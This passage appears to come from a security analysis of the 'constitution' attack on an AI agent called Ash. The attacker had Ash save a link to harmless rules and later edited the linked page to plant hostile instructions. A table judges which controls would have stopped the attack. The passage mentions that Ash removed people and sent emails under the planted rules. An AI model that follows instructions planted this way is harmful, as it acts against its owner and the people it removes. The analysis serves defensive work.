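In the constitution case, Taglicht got Ash to save a link to harmless rules, changed the linked page, and then asked Ash to follow it. Nobody has repeated the case with defences in place, so the answers in the table are judgements based on how each control works.

| Control | Would it have stopped the attack? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | No | Taglicht wrote from his own account, and Ash's emails really came from Ash |
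| A general warning or a vaccine | Perhaps for a while | Ash already refused about half the requests, and Taglicht reworded them |
| A filter on what Ash saved | No | The entry was a link to rules that were harmless at the time |
| Read-only instruction files | No | Taglicht's later rules were on the web page |
| Comparison between memories | No | There was only one constitution |
| A screen on retrieved memories | Only if it also checked the linked page | The stored entry never changed |
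| Standing rules from the owner only | Yes, if software enforced it | Taglicht had no authority over Ash |
| A fixed copy instead of a live link | Yes, for the later edits | Ash would have kept reading the original rules |
| Owner approval for risky actions | Probably | Wendler would have seen the removals and emails before they happened |
| A log of memory changes | No | It would have helped only with tracing the attack |

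Keeping a fixed copy takes little effort and suits this attack particularly well. The software could store the text that Ash first read, or a fingerprint of it, and ask Wendler before accepting a new version. Taglicht would then have had to put the hostile holidays in the first draft, where a filter or Wendler himself might have noticed them. But nobody could update the rules without Wendler's approval, and people usually keep such rules on a shared page because it is easy to update.

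Requiring the owner's approval for risky actions protects against more kinds of attack, but the protection depends on what the owner has already allowed. Wendler had earlier given an order to remove anyone who wanted Ash gone. If he had turned that order into a standing permission, the software would have let Ash remove Shapira without asking Wendler.
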